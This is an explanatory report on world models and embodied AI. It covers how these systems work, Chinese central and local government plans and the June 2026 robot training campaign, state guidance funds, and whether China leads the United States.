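# Chinese State Support for World Models and Embodied AI, and Whether China Leads the United States

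## What world models and embodied AI are, and what it means to lead in them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. Many companies call it physical AI. A world model is an AI model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an action. Developers increasingly use world models to train and control embodied AI systems. China's government has made embodied AI a national priority, partly because some prominent Chinese scientists regard it as a route to general AI. In 2026 several Western analysts argued that China had taken, or was taking, a lead over the United States in AI for the physical world. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a lead, which depends on what these systems are and how they work.

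### Embodied AI

China and the West define embodied AI in much the same way, according to *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The definition covers AI-powered hardware that takes in sight, sound or touch, makes its own decisions, carries out physical actions and learns from the results. The hardware can take any shape, so drones, four-legged robots and autonomous cars can all qualify.

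A humanoid robot, by contrast, is defined by its shape alone. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer note that many humanoids can do very little, such as sit at a reception desk and wave at visitors. A humanoid that dances on a stage may contain hardly any embodied AI, far less than a driverless taxi. Industrial robots are programmable factory machines, usually fixed arms that repeat one task, and they automated assembly lines long before generative AI existed. Software agents may be highly autonomous, but they fall outside the definition because they act only in digital environments, for instance by writing code.

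Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe embodied AI as a spectrum. They put the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Shenzhen company UBTech that can change its own batteries, near the lower end. At the far end would be fully autonomous machines that rely on a continuously updated world model, which in their judgement neither China nor the West had built by November 2025. Robot statistics mostly group machines by form, so one category can include machines from anywhere on the spectrum.

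### How a world model works

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, traces today's world models back to that idea.

A world model needs two inputs. One is the present state of the environment, meaning where everything is and how it is moving. The other is a proposed action. The output is a prediction of the next state. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, a survey of the field, write this as

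ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

where zₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action and f is the trained model. The hat marks ẑₜ₊₁ as a prediction, as opposed to the state that actually follows. To look further ahead, one feeds the prediction back in as the new present state, together with the next action in the plan. The model itself chooses nothing. A second program, the planner, proposes several actions, runs each of them through the model and compares the predicted results with the goal.

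Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup 10 centimetres to the right, to a mark 5 centimetres from the edge of the table. The planner considers three pushes. The model predicts that a 10-centimetre push low on the cup will leave it upright, about a centimetre short of the mark. It predicts that the same push at the height of the rim will tip the cup over, and that a low push of 20 centimetres will knock it onto the floor. The first two arm movements are nearly identical, so the planner needs a prediction of how the cup will respond to choose between them. It picks the first. After the arm makes the push, a new camera picture shows that the cup slid only 7 centimetres. The cup was fuller than the model had estimated. The planner then starts again from the new position, with 3 centimetres to go.

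A robot cannot observe the full state of the world directly. It has only observations, such as camera images, and an image may not show how heavy a cup is. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and World Labs, the company she runs, makes this gap between state and observation central to the meaning of the term. The model has to estimate the state from what the sensors have recorded so far, and many models predict the probabilities of a range of outcomes instead of a single outcome. *World Models*, by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives the general form as p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ). This is the joint probability of the next state sₜ₊₁, the next observation oₜ₊₁ and a reward rₜ (a number for how well the step served the goal), given the present state sₜ and the action aₜ.

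*Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016) describes a robot that planned pushes in roughly this way, using a model that predicted video. The robot could move objects absent from its training data, though only in simple tasks over short horizons. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes a more recent system. It converts the current camera image and a picture of the goal into arrays of numbers. It then draws 800 candidate movements at random, predicts the array each would lead to, keeps the candidates whose predictions are closest to the goal, and draws a new batch around those. After ten rounds, the arm makes one movement, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again. This took 16 seconds per movement on a single graphics card. The model had to infer the direction of the arm's axes from the image alone, so the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand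 before they found one that worked well. Errors also accumulate when the model bases predictions on its earlier predictions, so long plans are much harder than single pushes.

### Three things that go by the name

Chang (2026), in *What are AI ‘world models’*, reported for the South China Morning Post that there was little consensus on what a world model should look like, and that a growing number of Chinese companies were applying the term beyond its origins in physics simulation and robotics. The term commonly refers to three kinds of system.

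The most familiar world models generate video or 3D scenes. Some work from a text prompt. Interactive ones, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also respond to a user's moves. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, explains that if the user turns left, the system draws what should now be in view, and that frame becomes part of the input for the next one. Such systems optimise for visual appearance. In World Labs' example, the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but lose their coherent structure once you try to drive through the streets below. A generator could likewise produce a convincing video of a sliding cup but get the friction wrong.

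Some world models, such as V-JEPA 2, predict abstract states instead of generating images. During training, the developers hide blocks of a video, and the model learns to predict a compressed numerical summary of the hidden part instead of its pixels. As Tran puts it, the colour of a ball has no bearing on how it falls, so the summary can leave the colour out. This saves a great deal of computation. When Meta's researchers planned robot movements with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip company Nvidia, each movement took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates per round as they used with V-JEPA 2. The drawback of predicting abstract states is that people have no image to inspect, so they discover a wrong prediction from what the robot does.

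Developers also train or test robots and cars in simulators. Engineers have built these by hand for decades, with programmed physics. A learned simulator gets its behaviour from data, which makes new environments quicker to create. *World Models* (2018), the paper by Ha and Schmidhuber that made the term influential in modern machine learning, describes an agent that learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside a model's imitation of a video game. The British self-driving company Wayve generates rare road scenes, such as sudden cut-ins, for the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues describe a risk of training and testing in the same learned simulator. If the simulator understates how easily a car skids in the rain, a car trained in it learns to drive too fast and still passes the test.

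The categories overlap. Generators and abstract predictors differ in what they predict, while a simulator is defined by its use, so a video generator that responds accurately to actions can also serve as a simulator. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) uses a stricter definition than most, requiring a world model to predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, in a form that helps the robot act. Under that definition, a company whose generator produces impressive, plausible video may still not have a world model, so any count of Chinese and American world models depends on the definition used.

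### Robot control models, and how they differ

A robot control model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) gives the usual notation as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where π is the control model, oₜ combines the camera images, the instruction and readings of the robot's own position, and Aₜ is a short sequence of upcoming movements.

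Given an image of the table and the words "push the cup to the mark", a VLA outputs the push directly, imitating the demonstrations in its training data. It is fast because it typically doesn't compare alternatives or explicitly predict where the cup will end up. Kadam and Parsa describe models that compute an output a few times per second, whereas V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds. Lu and colleagues see a weakness in long tasks, where a movement that looks sensible now can make a later step impossible.

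Hou and colleagues show that control models and world models are closely related mathematically, because both can be derived from the same joint probability, p(o′, a′ | o, l). Here o is the present observation, l is the instruction, and o′ and a′ are the future observations and actions. Summing over every possible future observation gives a distribution over actions, which is a control model. A world model is the distribution over future observations when the actions are fixed.

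| System | Input | Output | With the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Present state and a proposed action | Predicted next state | Where the cup will be after this push |
| Robot control model | Camera images and an instruction | Movements | The push |
| Inverse dynamics model | Images before and after a change | The movements that link them | The push that would turn one picture into the other |
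| World-action model | Camera images and an instruction | Future images and movements together | The push and its expected result |

Developers combine world models and control models in several ways. An early method generates a short video of the task going well, then uses an inverse dynamics model to work out the movements from the video. The two models stay separate and reusable, but the method fails when the video looks right but shows something the arm's actions would not cause. A world-action model is a single network trained to do both jobs, and some of these models skip generating the video while the robot is running to save time. In other systems, the world model ranks candidate movements or generates synthetic practice data for a control model. Hou and colleagues consider it an open question whether a network first trained to generate video controls robots better than one of the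 same size first trained on images and text. The country with the best world models would therefore not necessarily have the best robot control.

All these methods benefit from recordings that pair what a machine sensed with what it did. Zhang and colleagues call such data the scarcest input in the field. Firms can't scrape it from the web, so they have to gather it by running machines, often with a human controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). China's factories and robot fleets matter to the question of whether it leads largely because they can produce this data.

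### The claim that China leads

In *The AI Race Enters the Physical World*, a September 2026 essay for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank on transatlantic affairs, Beniamino Irdi separates two paths for AI. He says the United States leads on the first, which extends large language models. On the second, which concerns systems that model the physical world and act in it, he writes that "China is ahead in building the substrate". The substrate is the base on which working systems might be built, above all the capacity to manufacture them in quantity, so his claim leaves open how good the systems are. Irdi opens with the humanoid robots that danced and sparred for the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, on his visit to China in February 2026, but he grants that a scripted show is little evidence by itself of how mature the technology is. For the American lead, he cites Stanford's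 counts of 50 notable AI models from US institutions in 2025 against 30 from China, and private AI investment of $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion. Those figures cover AI in general, not language models alone.

Tran goes further in her July 2026 primer, describing world models as a frontier on which China "holds a deliberate, state-backed lead". She cites a 2025 Chinese research roadmap that names world models as a priority, an analysis by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (a body that advises Congress) of the data that China's factories generate, and the Chinese military's interest in autonomous systems. This is evidence of intent and favourable conditions, but it includes no comparison of Chinese and American world models. In the primer's conclusion she writes instead that "China is pursuing a deliberate lead", a different claim that is much easier to support.

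American policymakers were warned earlier, in an April 2026 Politico feature that The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models* summarises. Russell Wald, who directs the Stanford institute, recalled warning Congress about language models before ChatGPT, without success, and said that many lawmakers now did not know what a world model was. His worry about China was that, if a breakthrough in world models came, the United States would have given these systems a brain but would lack the supply chains for the hardware. Blaine Fisher of Tulane University added that world models need robots and other physical equipment as well as large amounts of data. The Decoder itself goes further, describing China as "already pulling ahead in robotics". It mentions a two-legged robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor that broke the human half-marathon record,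 though running does not involve handling objects.

Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for uncrewed vehicles and so is not a neutral witness, drew the same contrast at a House subcommittee hearing. He said that America might still be ahead on the brains, but "we are losing the race to build and deploy the bodies", according to Nextgov's *US needs to flesh out strategy to counter China's robotics advances* (2026). An article in Time is blunter, describing China as "currently winning the robotics revolution". Wald, Zhang and colleagues are more reserved in a brief published three months after the Politico feature. They describe how China has prioritized and funded physical AI and provided shared data infrastructure for it, but they consider it uncertain whether emphasizing physical data and deployment can reduce China's reliance on frontier computing power.

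### Four senses of "lead"

These statements conflict less than they appear to, because they are about different things. Irdi describes an industrial base, Tran a class of AI model, and Robbins the building and deployment of machines. A country can lead in inputs (the money, people, data and parts that go into the technology) or in output (such as the number of robots its firms build or papers its researchers publish). It can also lead in capability (what its systems can do) or in use (the work that machines do in practice on roads and in factories and homes).

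A country can lead by one measure and lag by another. MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, reports that China has more industrial robots installed than any other country, but that its humanoid sector depends on Nvidia's AI chips and software, though Chinese firms are rapidly developing domestic substitutes. China therefore leads in the use of industrial robots, most of which don't need a world model, but is weak in the inputs for humanoids. Production totals are also a poor guide to capability, because a humanoid that waves at visitors counts the same as one that can sort unfamiliar parts.

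Capability is the hardest of the four to establish, and it does not guarantee use. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. World Labs wrote in June 2026 that almost all recent robot demonstrations had taken place in heavily constrained laboratories, with few objects and short tasks. That may be somewhat too harsh, because Kadam and Parsa also mention proprietary models that clean homes absent from their training data. Even a very good model also needs affordable, reliable hardware, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the software, hardware and data ecosystem for physical AI does not yet exist at scale. Zhang and colleagues point out that some warehouse robots already work reliably within narrow limits, so a country could lead in use without leading in capability by deploying a great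 many modest robots.

The best argument for treating the four as one is that they may strengthen each other over time. Working robots produce data that improves the models, and better models allow robots to do more work. Zhang and colleagues accept that early deployment can yield proprietary data and help set standards, and the commission that Tran cites calls China's version of this the "physical loop". Evidence on the strength of the loop is mixed so far. LingBot-VLA, one of the control models in Kadam and Parsa's survey, improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, which favours whoever runs the most robots. But an earlier model, RT-1, gained more from variety in its data than from volume, and a thousand robot arms repeating the same weld add little variety. V-JEPA 2 learned to plan arm movements from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, all from an existing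 dataset, after training on a very large collection of ordinary video. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer also found that Chinese developers often struggle to get data from China's factories, and that some industry leaders had asked the government to open datasets held by its agencies and state-owned enterprises.

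## What Chinese government plans say and commit to

In May 2023 embodied AI was one item in a notice from Beijing's city government. By October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee had singled it out for faster development, and in June 2026 two national agencies gave ten provinces and cities less than six months to put robots to regular work. The documents issued over this period are instructions to officials. None is a law, and hardly any require private companies to do anything. Ministries, provinces and cities turn the priorities of the bodies above them into plans, quotas and subsidies. A document's force therefore depends on who issued it and on whether it sets a numerical target and a deadline and names an office that must report back.

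### The documents in order

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a CSET study, begins its chronology of official support with the Beijing notice of May 2023. The notice was about general AI and listed embodied intelligence as one of several new paths, along with general agents and brain-like intelligence. In November 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a national guiding opinion on humanoid robots. The ministry wanted batch production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027, and it listed a robot "brain" based on large AI models first among the technologies to develop. The ministry uses guiding opinions to tell local industry departments what it favours, but they create no legal duty for firms.

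Beijing's February 2025 action plan was much more specific. The city committed to developing more than 100 key technologies, deploying about 10,000 embodied robots and building an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion), all by 2027. City departments may have to answer to their superiors for these targets, but robot makers in Beijing are not required to contribute to them.

In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang included embodied AI in the Government Work Report for the first time. The report is the premier's annual address to the national legislature and sets the agenda for every ministry. Hannas and colleagues cite press reports that about ten provinces and municipalities had included embodied AI or intelligent robots in their own work reports. Such a mention makes a technology a higher priority but comes with no target or budget.

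Shanghai's plan, published in August 2025, runs to 2028 and aims for breakthroughs in embodied models, a local concentration of firms and "internationally leading products". Its practical effect depends heavily on the city's districts, because companies can apply for support only at that level. In February 2026, Shanghai's Minhang District Economic Commission cited the city plan in *Policy Measures to Promote Embodied AI Innovation* (2026) as its reason for subsidising robot components and computing, at up to 30% of a firm's costs.

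Also in August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its opinion on AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the whole economy. It aims for adoption of intelligent devices and software agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Robots are a small part of this, and China could meet both targets with phones and office software alone.

The Central Committee's October 2025 plenum on the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, named embodied AI, brain-computer interfaces and a handful of other technologies as targets for accelerated development. The advisory firm China Policy, in *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, counts embodied AI among six top-priority future industries for the period. Ministries and provinces have to fit their own plans to the five-year plan, so this is about as strong a statement of priority as the Chinese system produces, though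 it doesn't settle how much anyone will spend.

In August 2026 the industry ministry opened a draft framework for humanoid robot standards to public comment. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026), the ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. They would cover methods for testing and grading what robots can do, a unique identifier for each machine, and requirements for robots in factories. The framework was still not final when a ministry official spoke about it in October. If buyers or regulators insist on the standards, they could eventually constrain manufacturers more than any of the plans. The draft defines a humanoid as a machine that can perform complex tasks autonomously, which would exclude many robots counted as humanoids in today's production figures.

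### The June 2026 campaign

The most demanding document is a notice that the industry ministry issued on 9 June 2026 with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees companies owned by the central government. The ministry's news account, *Ministry and State-Assets Commission Launch 2026 Real-World Training Campaign* (2026), includes the full text. The two agencies addressed the notice to central state firms and to the industry departments of Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) reported in February that many of these firms had already formed an embodied AI consortium under SASAC's guidance.

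*Real-World Training Takes Humanoid Robots from "Usable" to "Useful"* (2026), written by the ministry's science and technology department for the trade newspaper China Electronics News, explains why the ministry thought a campaign was necessary. It lists shortcomings in models, hardware, the fit between robots and workplaces, and data from real machines. The department wanted robots to move from "kung fu mode" to "work mode". Shared training sites would spare companies the cost of building their own.

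Each of the ten provinces and cities must first select at least 20 real workplaces, such as a service counter or a workstation on a production line, and each participating state firm must select at least 10. The site's owner opens it to robots, alters it as little as possible and supplies data about the workflow. The owner forms a consortium with a robot maker, which suppliers, model developers and research institutes can join. The members agree on targets, who owns the intellectual property and how to divide the profits. They then train the robot on the job until they have a "skill package" that another site could use. Finally, the owner, or a third party it appoints, writes a test, measures the robot's success rate, safety, economic viability and effect on efficiency, and issues a report. If a solution passes, provinces and state firms are to promote it at similar sites.

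The official reporting form, *Work Plan for Humanoid Robot and Embodied AI Real-World Training (Template)*, includes a worked example from the end of a battery production line, where workers face some risk from electric arcs when they plug in test connectors carrying several hundred volts. A robot doing this job must identify the parts with at least 98% accuracy, position the plug to within half a millimetre and half a degree, complete each cycle in 15 seconds, and succeed at least 99% of the time. This is far more demanding than a dance routine, but it is one narrow job. At full speed, a robot would make 240 attempts an hour and could fail twice an hour and still meet the 99% requirement.

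The campaign comes closer to being binding than any of the earlier plans, because it gives named offices a quota and deadlines of 30 June for work plans and 30 November for a summary of results. But the notice contains no penalty for offices that fall short and no central budget. Provinces are to find subsidies themselves, and good performers receive preference in later policies, standards and projects. The testing also has a weakness, because the site owner may be a state firm with its own quota and may write the test that determines whether it has met that quota.

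The Chinese text of the headline goal calls for more than 100 high-value applications, which should help to form *wantai ji guimo luodi nengli*, the capacity for deployment on a scale of 10,000 units. Xinhua's English report on the draft standards also translates this as "deployment capacity". Two other reports describe a stronger goal. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reported a target of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of the year, and Tian's *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry* (2026), written for the South China Morning Post, described support for the deployment of 10,000 units. Under the Chinese wording, a province could argue that it had contributed to the capacity with tested robots, willing suppliers and a few dozen machines at work.

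The term "robots" is broader than the headlines suggest, because the reporting form also counts four-legged machines and a residual category of other types. The form's worked example has a deployment target of 10 robots. If that were typical, the 200 sites required from the ten provinces and cities would hold 2,000 robots, and the state firms would need 800 more sites to bring the total to 10,000. The example is only illustrative, and a warehouse might take many more than ten. Still, a goal of 10,000 working robots looks ambitious. When the campaign began, the robot maker AgiBot had just livestreamed one of its models working an eight-hour shift at a tablet factory in Nanchang, and it planned to expand that model's deployment to 100 units in the third quarter, according to Economic Information Daily's *Two Departments Launch Real-World Training Campaign* (2026).

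The only official progress figure so far dates from 19 October, when Wei Wei, head of the ministry's science and technology department, said that embodied AI products were being tested and deployed in more than 300 priority scenarios, including warehousing, catering, retail and household services. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) reported his remarks on the state website China.org.cn. The figure is well above the goal of 100 applications, but it combines trials with regular use, so it isn't a count of sites that have passed a test. Wei also gave production totals, for which the campaign has no target, but didn't say how many robots had been deployed. The provinces' and firms' own summaries were due on 30 November, and neither agency appeared to have published anything from them by the first days of December.

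### Local pilots, then national scale

The campaign follows a method that Chinese governments use in many fields. A few places try something, the central government picks what worked, and other places copy it. The ministry's slogan for robots is "validate one, deploy a batch, bring along a whole area". Provinces outside the first ten can also submit plans.

Embodied AI policy as a whole has grown in much the same way. Beijing's city government promoted the field about half a year before the industry ministry issued its opinion. The humanoid robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai began as local institutions in 2023, and the state gave both national status in 2024. Chongqing, which is not among the ten, runs a smaller version of the method. In *Call for a Third Batch of Embodied AI Project Needs* (2026), the city's economic and information commission says its rule is to open workplaces in batches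 as they mature. It started with advanced manufacturing, then invited proposals from elderly care, property management, farming and other services, and for dirty or dangerous jobs.

The method has clear advantages for such an immature technology. A failed trial affects only one workstation, and the notice instructs provinces to keep the option to withdraw in fields where the technology changes quickly. Site owners must also provide information about the workflow to take part, which partly addresses Chinese developers' complaint that factories won't share their data. China Policy sees the quotas and the duty to replicate successful solutions as what is really new, and describes the campaign as a state-led mechanism for scaling up rather than another demonstration programme.

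This approach also has familiar disadvantages. Local governments that receive the same signal tend to build the same thing. The drafters evidently expected this, because the notice warns provinces against crowding into the same types of site, and the form counts near-identical sites as one. The notice also asks for sites with clear needs, well-understood conditions, a high degree of standardisation and good economics. Those are sensible places to begin, but they are also the easiest. The "validate one, deploy a batch" formula depends on the first site resembling the rest, and a robot that succeeds at an easy site may do badly in an ordinary factory.

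### Where the texts mention world models

Most of this policy concerns robots. The claim that China has a state-backed lead in world models also requires evidence that the state has prioritized world models specifically. There is some such evidence, but less than one might expect.

The Beijing city government's plan of February 2025 lists an "embodied intelligent world model simulation platform" among its key tasks, alongside a data collection platform and test sites for robots. The world model here serves as a simulator. The plan lists a robot "brain" and "cerebellum" separately and puts them first. In Chinese policy, the brain usually means the software that perceives a scene and plans a task, and the cerebellum means the software that controls movement.

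The other clear mention is in a white paper on embodied AI that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025. It lists 15 key research areas, including "embodied world model construction," touch and other senses, navigation, swarms, safety, and even consciousness and emotion. Hannas and colleagues describe the white paper as China's first attempt at a development roadmap for the field. It may well be the 2025 roadmap that Tran cites. If so, it is weak support for her claim, because an association of researchers has no power to direct ministries or spend public money, and such a long list does not show which areas are priorities.

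National policy mostly uses terms other than "world model". The passage that Hannas and colleagues quote from the 2023 opinion refers to a robot brain based on large AI models. The June 2026 notice calls for embodied foundation models, motion control algorithms and more robust "brain and cerebellum" models, but the notice, the ministry's explanation and the reporting form never use the term *shijie moxing* (world model). The notice asks robot makers to work on scene understanding, task planning, execution, cooperation with people, continual learning and reliability. A world model could help with planning, and simulation platforms are among the products the notice is meant to promote, but a company could meet every requirement just as well with a robot control model that makes no explicit predictions.

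Commentators then add the term "world model" themselves. In Economic Daily's *Humanoid Robots Speed Up the Move to Work Mode* (2026), An Yun, of a private research institute, argued that training at real sites would improve robots' ability to build world models, and he expected progress from architectures that combine world models with VLAs. His technical forecast is reasonable, but the ministry did not make it. In a brokerage note that the financial site CFi.CN summarised in *World Models Become a New Track for Physical AI* (2026), analysts go further. They believe China advances world models by "implicit embedding", through AI Plus and through local projects such as Beijing's simulation platform and an industrial data collection in Jiangsu. Brokers have an interest in finding policy support for the shares they cover. The analysts also concede that the support is only implicit, which makes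 it hard to tell apart from support for robots in general.

A plan can support world models without naming them. Subsidies for robot brains, computing and data can pay for world models, and a ministry may prefer to let engineers choose the method. But China's robot policy does not show that the state favors world models over other ways of controlling robots. On this evidence, the explicit commitment to world models is municipal, while the national commitment is to embodied AI.

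### What the state wants from robots

Officials cite growth most often as their aim. Wei presented humanoids as an entry point for a wider embodied AI industry and a boost to commerce. Self-reliance is a close second. Beijing's plan calls for domestic chips for robots, and a development zone in the city aims for "full-stack autonomy" by 2030. Wei Kai, director of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, told Economic Information Daily that the June campaign would bring orders for Chinese motors, reducers and sensors.

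The aim of caring for an ageing population shows in the June notice, which includes medical and elderly care among its workplaces. Beijing's and Shanghai's goal of internationally leading products reflects ambitions abroad. So does the work on standards, since exporters benefit when foreign buyers adopt standards the exporters already follow. Military strength is the hardest aim to trace in these documents. The "special" category in the June notice covers safety, rescue and disaster relief. However, Hannas and colleagues point out that Hefei, one of the robotics hubs, is also a centre of the policy of joining civilian and military technology.

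The main dispute is over general AI. Hannas and colleagues argue that China regards embodied AI as a critical pathway to general AI, and that national and local governments support the effort. They quote many senior scientists, including Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who called embodied general AI the next step after large language models. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argued that embodiment will bring AI to a general level because human intelligence depends on interaction with the physical environment as well as on thought. Some official documents also link embodied AI to general AI. A guide to grading embodied AI, which the National Library of Standards issued in October 2024, has general AI as its final stage, and in April 2025 Shanghai put an embodied AI training facility first in a list of tasks for general AI.

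Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, thinks policymakers have different priorities. In his view, they want AI to be a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across many industries as electricity did. If he is right, a robot that plugs in battery connectors is what the policy is meant to produce, whether or not it contributes to a more general intelligence.

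Part of the disagreement comes from the sources each side relies on. Hannas and colleagues rely heavily on scientists, who have reasons to claim a grand purpose for their field when they seek funding, though many surely believe in it. The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, so a city plan for it may be less ambitious than it looks in English. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of the research will speed up general AI and how much will simply make robots more useful.

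Where the state has set quotas and deadlines, the evidence fits Chan's view better. The June notice doesn't mention general AI. It measures success rates, efficiency and cost at particular workstations. People in industry read it the same way. Ge Jin, president of a Chinese company that builds industrial robots, told Economic Daily that a robot must first reach acceptable precision, speed and return on investment in one specific task, and that the ability to generalise has commercial value only then. But a government that saw robots as the road to general AI would also want thousands of them at work collecting data, so the two readings predict much of the same behaviour. Hannas and colleagues say that Chinese policymakers see no contradiction between the two goals. If so, officials haven't needed to choose between them, and their plans can't show which they would give up first.

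### How much weight plans can bear

China's plans are good evidence of what the government intends. Embodied AI rose from a city notice to the Central Committee's agenda in about two and a half years, and each step made it safer for a provincial official or a state bank to back the field. The plans are poor evidence of spending, because the central documents mostly leave the funding to others, and even poorer evidence of results.

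Training centres, where robots record data for control models, show how far results can diverge from plans. City plans called for the centres, and cities across the country built them. In August 2026 CAICT and two partners reviewed the outcome in *Research Report on Embodied AI Training Grounds*. They described construction as only the first step and found that the centres duplicated one another's tasks and produced limited usable data, which lacked variety and was shared too little. They also found that no sustainable business model had yet emerged.

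## Public money: funds, subsidies and state purchases

Chinese governments fund embodied AI by buying shares in companies through investment funds, subsidising projects and purchases, and buying robots themselves. Nearly all the very large figures reported are for the investment funds, including the 1 trillion yuan that some reports describe as robotics money. The figures for subsidies and purchases are much smaller, but they are closer to what robot companies have actually received.

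### From state capital to companies

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), introduced government guidance funds in 2005. Under official trial rules of January 2026, such a fund uses money from a government's budget, alone or with other investors' money, to buy shares in companies and steer private capital towards chosen industries. The other investors may be banks, state-owned companies or private firms. Often the fund invests in smaller sub-funds, whose managers raise more money and choose the companies.

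Figures for the eastern province of Shandong, published by the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2023), illustrate each step. The provincial finance department set up a fund in 2018 with 20 billion yuan. By October 2023 the fund had paid in 20.4 billion and held stakes in 140 sub-funds, and 180.9 billion yuan had gone into 1,446 projects, almost nine yuan for each yuan of provincial money. The province also credited the fund with drawing in 499.6 billion yuan from other investors. That is far more than the projects received through the funds, so it presumably includes money that others spent alongside them. Depending on which official figure is used, the same fund could be reported as worth 20 billion, 181 billion or 500 billion yuan.

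Shandong raised its money, but many funds don't. A fund's headline size is usually its target, so it can include money nobody has promised yet. Huanqiu cites a count of 2,107 government funds at the end of 2022, with a combined target of 12.84 trillion yuan. Investors had committed 6.51 trillion, about half. A commitment is only a promise to pay when the fund's managers ask for the money.

A guidance fund also differs from a subsidy because the state receives shares, which it hopes to sell later. The investment subsidises the company only to the extent that the state accepts worse terms or more risk than a private investor would. In January 2025 the cabinet issued the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* to try to correct problems in how some funds were run. CSET's introduction to its translation lists these problems, including local governments using funds to poach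 companies from their neighbours and managers being too afraid of losses to back risky firms.

### The trillion-yuan fund

In March 2025 the NDRC announced plans for a national venture capital fund, which officials expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and the private sector over 20 years, according to a press release from the industry's trade body (IFR, 2025). The release's title, *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries*, omits that the sum was an expectation and included private money.

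When the fund opened on 26 December 2025, the central government put in 100 billion yuan, a tenth of the 1 trillion yuan target, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). Officials hope to raise the rest through three regional funds and, below them, more than 600 sub-funds. MERICS wrote in April 2026 that the national and regional funds had "allocated" 1 trillion yuan, but that is the total officials hope to raise.

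China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) put the three regional funds at more than 50 billion yuan each. Company records give a better idea of how far the fund-raising had got. GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) reported registered contributions of 29.6 billion, 47.1 billion and 45.05 billion yuan, or about 122 billion in total. If all the central money passes through the regional funds, other investors had registered only about 22 billion at that level. The sub-funds under them would have to raise most of the remaining 878 billion.

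The fund is not dedicated to robotics either. According to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), its first preliminary agreements covered chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace, AI, future energy and other strategic sectors. Robot companies could qualify under AI or as another strategic sector. At least 70% of the capital is for seed- and early-stage firms. Particle.news' *China Launches Three Hard-Tech VC Funds Under New National Guidance Program*, which summarises state media, adds that the regional funds target start-ups valued below 500 million yuan and cap each investment at 50 million yuan. By mid-2026 investors valued Galbot, a leading Chinese robot company, and three of its competitors at more than 20 billion yuan each, more than forty times the valuation limit. The fund may help the next generation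 of robot start-ups a good deal, but it does little to explain the rise of the current leaders.

Zhu Yanran (2025) explains in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* that the fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its stakes. If it raised the full 1 trillion yuan it hopes for, it would invest an average of 100 billion a year across all sectors for the first decade and nothing after that. Averaged over all 20 years, that is 50 billion a year. The central government's contribution averages 10 billion a year over the first decade. Officials have not announced a share for embodied AI, so the table shows the annual amount for several possible shares, in billions of yuan.

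| Share going to embodied AI | 1 trillion over 20 years | 1 trillion over the 10 investing years | Central money only, over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 100 | 10 |

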